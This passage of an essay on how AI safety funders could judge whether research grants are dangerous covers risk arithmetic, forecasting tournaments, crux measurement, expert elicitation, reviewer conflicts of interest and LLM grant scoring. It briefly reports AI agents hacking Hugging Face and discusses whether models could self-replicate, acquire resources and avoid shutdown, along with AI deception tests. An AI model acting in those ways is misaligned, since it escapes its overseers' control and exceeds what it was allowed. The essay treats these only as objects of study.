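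Ord and colleagues' formula still works with larger probabilities. Suppose an applicant argues that its project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm. The funder thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of harm if it is. The overall chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.1 percent plus 0.2 × 5 percent, or about 1.1 percent. If the applicant refined its figure to 0.01 percent, the total would barely change. If independent experts instead checked the argument and reduced the chance of a flaw to one in twenty, the total would fall to about 0.35 percent.

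The same reasoning applies to critics. Suppose a critic's argument implies a 10 percent chance of harm, but the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound. If the chance of harm is only 0.1 percent when the argument is flawed, the funder should estimate the overall chance at about 5 percent.

Applicants could copy the structure of the LHC argument. A group might argue that its methods can't help anyone train more powerful systems, that it will keep any results that could help private, and that a leak would do little harm because companies already have better methods. Together, these arguments are much stronger than three that depend on one assumption. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommended having a separate team search for flaws, and Ord and colleagues made a similar proposal. A funder could pay for such a team with a tiny fraction of a grant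 like Resolution's.

Funders also have less power over AI than over colliders or mirror bacteria. A few governments pay for large colliders, and building a mirror bacterium would take large investments over a decade or more, but AI companies can pay for their own research. Federal virus rules do not cover private laboratories, and an AI funder's rules would not cover most of the organisations doing the most powerful work. A funder's refusal matters most for projects that only philanthropists would support.

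The tuberculosis projects show the risk of wording a funder's rules too broadly. A ban on "research that could advance AI capabilities" would cover much safety work, because understanding a system often helps people improve it. A rule against releasing software that lets agents train more powerful models without supervision would be narrower and easier to apply. But it would leave out some dangers, just as a ban on mirror cells doesn't cover mirror ribosomes, so the funder would have to revise it as the technology changed.

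Timing also made a large difference. Brookhaven's panel met when the collider was nearly ready, and finding it dangerous would have been very expensive. The mirror-life group raised the alarm before anyone had built a laboratory around the idea. An AI funder can follow that group's example by assessing harm before it helps to found an organisation. It can also follow Kent's advice and write down, before it has a particular applicant in mind, how much risk it would accept.

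NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commits the biology funders who sign it to review biosafety and biosecurity before deciding on a grant and to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. The first three signatories were the Global Health Security Fund, Sentinel Bio and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. AI safety funders could adopt a similar commitment without agreeing on how dangerous any particular project is.

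## Can people who disagree about AI danger find out what would settle it?

Even when funders agree on how to review dangerous projects, their advisers may disagree about how dangerous a particular project is. The advisers may make more progress if they look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of someone in the dispute. For someone worried about capability spillover, a crux might be whether a project's software is better than what AI companies already use, which a funder could find out. The best-documented search for cruxes about AI danger took place in 2023 and found only weak ones.

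### Four months of argument

The search grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran from June to October 2022. The institute reports that the tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, mostly on political questions that resolve within two years.

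*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

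The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people must reach the same estimate if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's estimates and trust each other's rationality. Bostrom and colleagues note that it is doubtful whether people in real disputes start from the same assumptions. Some readers of the tournament results explained the disagreement more simply, saying that the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on the best arguments for worrying about AI.

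### Eight weeks with 22 people

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) defines as a method in which opponents jointly design decisive tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the collaboration.

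The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The worried group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so their estimates don't show what experts in general believe.

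The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

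| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
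| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Talking to the sceptics therefore seems to have changed the worried participants' estimates even less than the table suggests.

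Each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar to happen once AI became much more capable than people.

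### How to calculate the value of a crux

A question makes a good crux if its answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called value of information. It starts from a standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50 percent and disappears at 0 and 100 percent. If U is the harm people disagree about and C is the possible crux, the value of C is the amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove on average:

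value of C = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Suppose an assessor thinks a project has a 10 percent chance of leading to serious harm. A possible crux is whether an AI developer will adopt the project's methods within a year, which the assessor thinks is 20 percent likely. The assessor would raise the estimate of harm to 30 percent if the developer adopted them and lower it to 5 percent if it didn't. Measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, the assessor's uncertainty about harm is 0.141 now, and would be 0.265 after a yes and 0.086 after a no. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 0.122, so learning the answer would remove about 14 percent of the uncertainty on average.

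Few participants had a question that good. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked each person's own best question, it removed about 5 percent of the uncertainty for the median worried participant and 10 percent for the median sceptic.

A funder may care more about whether answering a question would bring two people closer. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of harm at 10 percent and a second puts it at 1 percent, a gap of 9 points. The second assessor gives adoption only a 5 percent chance, and would raise the estimate of harm to 10 percent if adoption happened and lower it to 0.5 percent if it didn't. The first would move to 30 percent or 5 percent, so the gap would widen to 20 points with adoption and shrink to 4.5 without it. Combining the two assessors' odds gives adoption about a 10 percent chance, so the expected gap is about 6 points, down from 9.

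If both assessors had given adoption the same probability, the expected gap would still be 9 points, provided the same person remained more worried after either answer. Each person's current estimate is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A question therefore narrows the expected gap only if people disagree about those probabilities.

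In the 2023 study, the question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that, outside the laboratory, the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with the pair of participants for whom it was typical.

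| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe by 2100, now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Worried participant | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They calculate that the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, or by about 1.2 points (5 percent). The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure. Weighting the two possible gaps directly, as in the invented example, gives a reduction of about one point. Either way, these two people would still disagree almost as much, and the narrowing would come from a "no" answer, which would reassure the worried participant.

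### Evidence that persuades only one side

Participants in the study were also asked about a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had considered it carefully would accept. If a panel chosen by the worried group decided by 2030 that one existed, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25 percent to 2 percent, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. So if a project like Resolution succeeded completely, the people who had feared AI most would feel much safer, but the sceptics might conclude that the money had bought very little safety.

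Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would learn a lot if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe. The median sceptic would learn nothing from that, so this answer would be expected to push the groups further apart. The sceptics cared more about superforecasters' opinions and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If METR found that models had the three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

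These answers may not be reliable. In one question, the institute asked participants how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among worried participants was 37 percent. When the institute asked for an hour's work on the question, the answer was 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate of that chance. A funder that asks advisers what would change their minds should give them time to think, and ask again later.

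### What has happened since

Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030. The METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, so an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, can't settle it alone.

AI has advanced quickly in two areas covered by the other questions. On a question about AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance and the median worried participant gave 10 percent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. On a question about AI's skill at forecasting, the median sceptic gave 19 percent and the median worried participant gave 33 percent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's finding that AI agents had probably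 matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters still led the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to be significant.

The participants' own forecasts suggest that these advances would hardly affect their disagreement. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant at 20 percent. If AI advanced in forecasting skill, the figures would be 0.20 percent and 26 percent.

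The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, but an AI system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

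In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger panel with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In one round, covered in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked how far AI would speed up AI research. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel also began repeating earlier questions, which lets researchers see who changed their mind as AI advanced.

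Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, used some of its results to score 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

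Todd found AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found worse results, with four of the five prominent predictions settled so far missing their deadlines. It grades what it calls the loudest predictions and counts an event that comes a year late as a miss. Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic growth and employment by now, so they predicted AI's effects better than its abilities.

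### Why a good record on progress is weak evidence about danger

Someone estimating the danger has to judge how capable AI will become, how likely capable systems are to cause harm, and how well people will respond. The records Todd compared mostly test the first judgment. In the 2023 study, both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100, yet their final estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

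Suppose one forecaster thinks very capable AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 0.03 percent. A second forecaster puts those chances at 90 percent and 25 percent, for an overall risk of 22.5 percent. If progress shows that the second forecaster was right about timing, the first should raise their estimate of the chance of arrival to 90 percent, but their estimate of the overall risk would still be only 0.09 percent.

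Several sceptics argued that AI would not become dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2100. That argument is weaker if AI has already developed faster than they expected. But the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions, so their accuracy gives a funder little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and funders rarely learn what harm their past grants did.

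### Collecting estimates about one project

A funder can ask narrower questions than the 2023 study did, and can choose between two established ways of collecting the answers.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts can then revise their own answers. The process usually takes two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague and easier to admit a mistake.

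Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which adds a discussion. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers without names and discuss why the answers differ. Each gives a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages the second estimates.

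For example, five assessors might put the chance of capability spillover from a project at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 60 percent, an average of 18. In the discussion, the most worried assessor says the project will publish its agent software, while the others had assumed it would not. The applicant confirms that the software will stay private. The assessors then revise their estimates to 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20 percent, an average of 11. If the applicant had confirmed the plan to publish, the other four would probably have raised their estimates instead.

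The IDEA protocol seems better suited to contested projects because experts can correct factual mistakes in discussion without being pushed to agree. NIH's reviewers announced their scores in front of one another, and different panels converged on different answers. With either method, the funder should record the reasons of anyone whose estimate remains far from the average.

Before making a grant, a funder can also ask a supporter and a critic to write a joint statement. It would list the facts they agree on, some questions with deadlines, the probability each person gives to each possible answer, and what each person would conclude from that answer. Without a record like this, people tend to remember their predictions in a way that favours them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, found that many political experts later remembered giving higher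 probabilities to what happened than they had.

*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the arguments into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. People writing a joint statement could divide their own arguments this way, so that nobody spends weeks looking for facts to settle a moral disagreement.

They should also agree in advance on how to score the result. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the many dated predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace when the predictions were grouped by category, but 75 percent when they were averaged individually. If a supporter and a critic chose the method after seeing the results, each would have a reason to prefer a different one.

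### Three predictions about capability spillover

Suppose a critic claims that a project's tools for automating alignment research will help companies build more powerful AI. The critic and a supporter of the project can write a prediction for each of the three conditions for spillover. In this invented example, each prediction's probability assumes that the predictions above it have come true.

| Condition | Prediction | Supporter | Critic |
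|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | By 30 June 2027, agents using the tools raise a named small model's score on a named test by at least 5 points, within a fixed computing budget | 70% | 90% |
| Advantage | By the same date, the gain is at least 2 points larger than the best publicly available tool achieves with the same budget | 10% | 60% |
| Adoption | By 31 December 2028, at least one of five named developers has used the tools to train a model it has released | 30% | 50% |

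Multiplying the probabilities gives a 2 percent chance of spillover for the supporter and 27 percent for the critic. They disagree mostly about whether the tools have an advantage. If they learned that the tools have none, both would agree that there is no spillover of this kind. Learning that the tools do have an advantage would raise the supporter's estimate to 30 percent and the critic's to 50, leaving them 20 points apart instead of 25. If we combine their odds of an advantage as Rosenberg and colleagues do, the expected gap after they find out is about 5 points.

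That is a much better crux than any in the 2023 study, partly because the numbers are invented, but also because it concerns only one route to harm and the answer would come in months. The supporter and the critic could still disagree about how much danger the spillover would create.

The funder could pay someone with no stake in the project to run the comparison privately, before anyone publishes the tools. The question needs careful wording, because different readers imagine different events. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought models might only barely pass the METR test. A result that alarms the critic could likewise look trivial to the supporter, so they should agree beforehand on how large a gain would matter.

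Adoption is harder to check because developers keep their training methods secret. The funder could ask them in confidence, and should record an unanswered question as unresolved, not as a no. It shouldn't use the overall speed of AI progress to detect spillover, because the effect of one project would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

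### Disagreements that no forecast settles

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a grant. Suppose they both think a project has a 3 percent chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 percent chance of causing an equally bad one. If one of them treats the two disasters alike, she would fund it, but if the other thinks causing a disaster is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, he would refuse because the 2 percent would count as 4.

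They may also disagree about which side has to prove its claim. Suppose a funder will accept up to a 1 percent chance of serious harm, and honest estimates for a project run from 0.1 to 5 percent. The funder should refuse if the applicant has to show that the risk is below the limit, but fund the project if the critic has to show that it is above. Better forecasts might narrow the range, but until it lies entirely on one side of the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

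Putting the whole burden of proof on the applicant would let anyone block a project by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* argues that before people let such a danger sway a decision, they should at least be confident that its probability is above some minimum, and should look for other possibilities with similar stakes. A funder could ask the critic for a plausible route to harm, then ask the applicant to show that the route is closed or very unlikely. The funder should choose this rule in advance, as Kent advised for limits on risk.

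People who disagree about the probability sometimes still want the same decision. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent, because both were "too damn high". Before paying for months of forecasting, a funder could ask its advisers how much risk they would accept from the project and whether any estimate within the disputed range would change their recommendation.

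## Who should judge: specialists, outsiders, people with a stake, or AI systems?

A funder has to choose whose opinions to collect. The people who know most about a contested project usually work on similar ones, so they may gain or lose from its success. An outsider has less at stake but may miss a flaw in the plan.

### What specialists know and what they favour

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased, and that the benefits of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

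An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method. Li used almost 100,000 applications, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have mixed the effect of closeness with that of quality. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers, but different numbers of permanent members among them.

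She also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. She looked for papers that each applicant had published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their citations.

Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant, quality predicted the outcome over 50 percent more strongly. Li estimated that removing both effects would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her warning that reviewers who favour their own subfields can still discourage newcomers.

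The advantage of specialists was therefore small, even when a bad decision only meant funding a less useful grant. Li didn't measure harm. A specialist who is fond of a method might both overrate its promise and underrate its danger, and that bias could then easily outweigh the benefit of their knowledge.

Specialists aren't always generous, though. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch describes a study led by Stephen Gallo in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew their field best. This doesn't contradict Li, because a reviewer can favour a subject and still be strict with the people who work on it.

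Specialists may also be biased because of how they became specialists. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people choose to research a question because they expect the research to be fruitful. Even if people's guesses are right on average, those who enter a field will tend to be the ones who guessed too high. Many alignment researchers probably overrate alignment research for this reason. They may also overrate the danger from AI, since people who think the danger is small have little reason to enter the field. A funder that consults only alignment researchers could therefore overestimate both the need for a project and its chance of success.

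### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Funders could choose experts by how well they judge instead of by their reputation. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the best-known method, the classical model. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that experts answer both target questions, which the funder wants answered, and test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions or soon will, but the experts don't.

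For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the four resulting ranges 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Cooke's method measures how far the actual shares differ from these:

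T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the expected share for each range and sₖ is the actual share. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. The first expert's four ranges contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a T of 1.5 and an accuracy score of 0.68. The second expert gives narrower ranges, and the counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half of the true answers fall outside the range that should contain 90 percent of them. This gives a T of 10.6 and a score of 0.014.

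The method then multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the first gets 96 percent of the weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

In one study, nine experts estimated how much invasive species had damaged fishing and other uses of the North American Great Lakes. They also answered 13 test questions about things like the weight of fish landed in 2006, which the government had not yet published. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. A combination that gave all the weight to two experts scored 0.93 for accuracy, while an equal average of all nine scored 0.04.

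Across 33 such studies, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Colson and Cooke also warn against letting experts choose whom to trust. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record, but not performance on the test questions. AI safety grantmakers rely heavily on conversations with peers, so they may be learning more about people's reputations than about their accuracy.

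Cooke has an obvious interest in the method's success, and some early tests were biased in its favor. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that one comparison scored the weighted answers with the same questions and formula used to set the weights. Later researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights then beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. This is better evidence, but it still covers only test questions, because nobody had measured the true answers to the target questions in any of the studies.

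### Why test questions about AI danger are hard to write

Cooke's method works only if people who do well on the test questions also judge the target questions well. General-knowledge questions won't do, because experts answer them no better than other people. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) asked security experts how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year, a question closely related to the attacks they then had to assess. No similar question exists for the chance that an AI project leads to a catastrophe, since there are no past cases to ask about. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of threat to humanity's survival. A funder couldn't use outcomes to score the people who made those claims.

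A funder could write test questions about the steps that come before harm. It might ask how many of 20 named safety tools AI companies adopted within a year, or pay for a private test of how much a tool improves an AI agent and ask experts to guess the result. Good answers would be a reason to trust someone's view of capability spillover. They would be less reason to trust that person's view of whether the spillover would hurt anyone, just as a forecaster's record on AI progress is little reason to trust their view of its dangers.

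Questions about AI also tend to have related answers. If progress is faster than expected, test scores, company revenue and security incidents may all turn out higher than the experts thought. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that one shared surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68 percent of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5 percent.

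Adding test questions helps only up to a point. In three social science studies that Calleo examined, 18 to 21 questions gave about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He also calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can give more information than about 15 independent ones. A funder should therefore mix questions about AI progress with questions about security practice, publication habits and past grants.

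*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses simple calibration exercises to train experts to express uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Workshop participants said that few people know both AI and the area where the harm would occur, such as biology. They suggested professional forecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that this would work for highly technical questions.

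Collecting the estimates is also slow, taking weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine cybersecurity experts. One of its models, for ransomware, has ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then went through a second round. That much work is reasonable for a grant like Resolution's, but not for a $50,000 one.

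### Can an official recognise a sound plan?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, doubts that officials could judge alignment plans. He imagines several AI teams asking for permission to continue. One says its AI rarely uses bad words, another has tests suggesting that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third says its AI behaves submissively. A fourth plans to organise many AIs into a bureaucracy to solve alignment, and a fifth expects its AIs to report one another's betrayals. Soares thinks officials can't tell which of these teams is safe, because the field has many promises and hunches but little theory to check them against.

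His argument concerns officials who decide which AI teams may proceed, but it also applies to funders without technical training, who hear the same competing claims, often from people who want their money.

One reply comes from the history of the atomic bomb. For about two years after President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium, physicists pressed the US government to pay for a large programme. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's work on it, couldn't easily tell whether they were right, because fission was so new that nearly all the experts were also asking for funds. Bush added engineers to a review committee, but they refused to estimate the time or cost of building a bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody on the committee objected. The bomb took less than four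 years but cost about $2 billion.

Bush waited for cheap experiments to show whether a chain reaction was possible. This was a sensible way to decide without trusting either side, though with hindsight he should have moved sooner. A funder can likewise pay for a small test of a disputed claim before paying for the whole project. This works for questions like whether a tool speeds up research, but less well for Soares's main worry. A small chain reaction is good evidence that a larger one is possible, but a method that succeeds on today's AI could still fail on a superintelligence.

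Another reply is that specialists have much the same difficulty. They disagree about most of the plans on Soares's list, so a funder that leaves the decision to specialists still has to choose which specialists to rely on, probably by reputation.

Funders also have an easier task than Soares's officials. They need to judge whether paying for a particular piece of research would add to the danger, not which plan would make superintelligence safe. A funder without technical training can see whether an applicant has answered a specific objection, what the applicant would accept as evidence of failure, and whether the critics agree about the facts. But OpenAI's debate experiments showed that people who follow both sides of an argument can't always tell which side is honest. Soares's argument is therefore a strong objection to outsiders certifying that a very capable AI is safe, but a weaker objection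 to their screening research grants with specialists' help.

### Money and friendships in late 2026

The specialists who could help often have ties to the projects they would judge or to the companies those projects might criticise.

Some of the ties to AI companies come through donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and much of the expected new money depends on AI companies' share sales. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her main example is Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving and was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

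Suppose a donor owns $5 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $20 million to a group that studies the company's products. A finding that lowers the share price by 1 percent costs the donor $50 million, more than twice the grant. The donor may welcome the finding anyway, and Stan doesn't show that any donor has discouraged one. But the findings that the public most needs would also cost the donor the most money. A fall in AI shares could also cut the budgets of many safety groups at once.

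AI companies also fund outside research directly. When OpenAI gave money to the UK's Alignment Project, it left the choice of projects to the existing selection process, which is much better than choosing them itself. But researchers who hope for more money from a company, or for access to its models, may still avoid subjects that would embarrass the company.

Friendship and employment may influence reviewers as much as money does. Geoffrey Irving went from running the Alignment Project's review to seeking a grant for his own organisation in about a year. Many people qualified to review Resolution may have applied to his earlier scheme, worked with one of the founders, or considered asking them for a job. In a field this small, a reviewer who calls a project dangerous may need its founders' approval a year later. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues,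 2026) notes that reviewers who fear retaliation may give hedged, borderline verdicts.

### What disclosure, recusal and paid critics can fix

When an adviser discloses an interest, the funder still doesn't know how much it changed the advice. Li uses a simple model of such advice. Suppose the funder's next best use of its money is worth 10 units. An honest adviser would recommend any project worth more than 10. An adviser who gains 2 units if the project goes ahead would recommend any project worth more than 8.

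If projects in the adviser's area are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 16, the recommended ones are worth 12 on average. The funder should still follow the advice, although it will sometimes pay for a project worth only 9. If the adviser gains 7 units, the recommended projects are worth 9.5 on average, and the funder would do better to ignore the advice. Disclosure can help a funder tell which case it is in, but in the second case the funder still makes no use of the adviser's knowledge.

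Under recusal, people with an interest take no part in the decision. NIH excludes an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussion and voting, but it allows reviewers who merely work on the same ideas. Such a rule is hard to apply in a small field. Suppose 40 people could assess a proposal from a team of ten, and each team member has worked with five of the 40, chosen at random. Only about ten of the 40 would have no tie to the team, and they would probably be the ones who knew least about its methods.

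A funder can still use the expertise of recused people by letting them explain the technical facts in writing while others estimate the harm and decide. Recusal is essential when someone at the funder stands to gain personally from a grant. But it can't remove an interest that everyone shares, as when all the available reviewers depend on the same few donors.

A paid critic can look for dangers that nobody else has a reason to look for. For $100,000, or about 0.06 percent of the Resolution grant, a funder could employ a specialist for several months to write the strongest case against a project. The fee should be the same whether or not the project gets its grant.

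Anyone paid to criticise will find something to criticise, so a long list of objections is weak evidence of danger. Wang and colleagues propose that the person who writes a critique shouldn't also recommend acceptance or rejection. Someone independent would first check whether the evidence supports the critique, the author could challenge it, and badly supported reviews that affected the decision would stay on record. The proposal is mainly for scientific conferences, and they support it with argument rather than experiment. It would suit a contested grant well, because it gives a critic influence without a veto. It doesn't help if the critic shares the field's assumptions or hopes for a grant from the same funder, so at least one critic should come from outside AI safety.

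### AI systems as reviewers

AI models have no careers or friendships to protect, and they can read every application in an afternoon. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tests whether models' scores match those of expert reviewers, using 142 applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden in 1994. Swedish law gives the public access to official documents, so the researchers could obtain both the applications and the reviewers' scores.

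The researchers scanned the applications, removed personal information and translated the Swedish ones into English. Six medium-sized models then scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4, using the descriptions on the original scale. The researchers repeated in the prompt that the year was 1994, so that the models wouldn't penalise old science. Each model scored each application five times, and the researchers averaged the results. They chose models that a funder could run on its own computers, since applications are usually confidential.

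| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Models with the average expert score, mean | 0.22 |
| Best model (Google's Gemma 3 27b) with the average expert score | 0.33 |
| Models with one another, mean | 0.34 |
| Two expert panels with each other, on 26 applications | 0.62 |

The best model therefore agreed with the experts about half as well as two panels agreed with each other, though the panels' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. Individual reviewers would probably agree less than panels do. If single-rater reliability is 0.2, as at many funders, one reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.29 with the average of three others. By that standard, the models did only a little worse than an extra human reviewer would in an ordinary competition.

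But the models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the whole proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not real evaluations. A model may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like. That can help with an ordinary application, but it does little to show whether an unusual project has a hidden danger.

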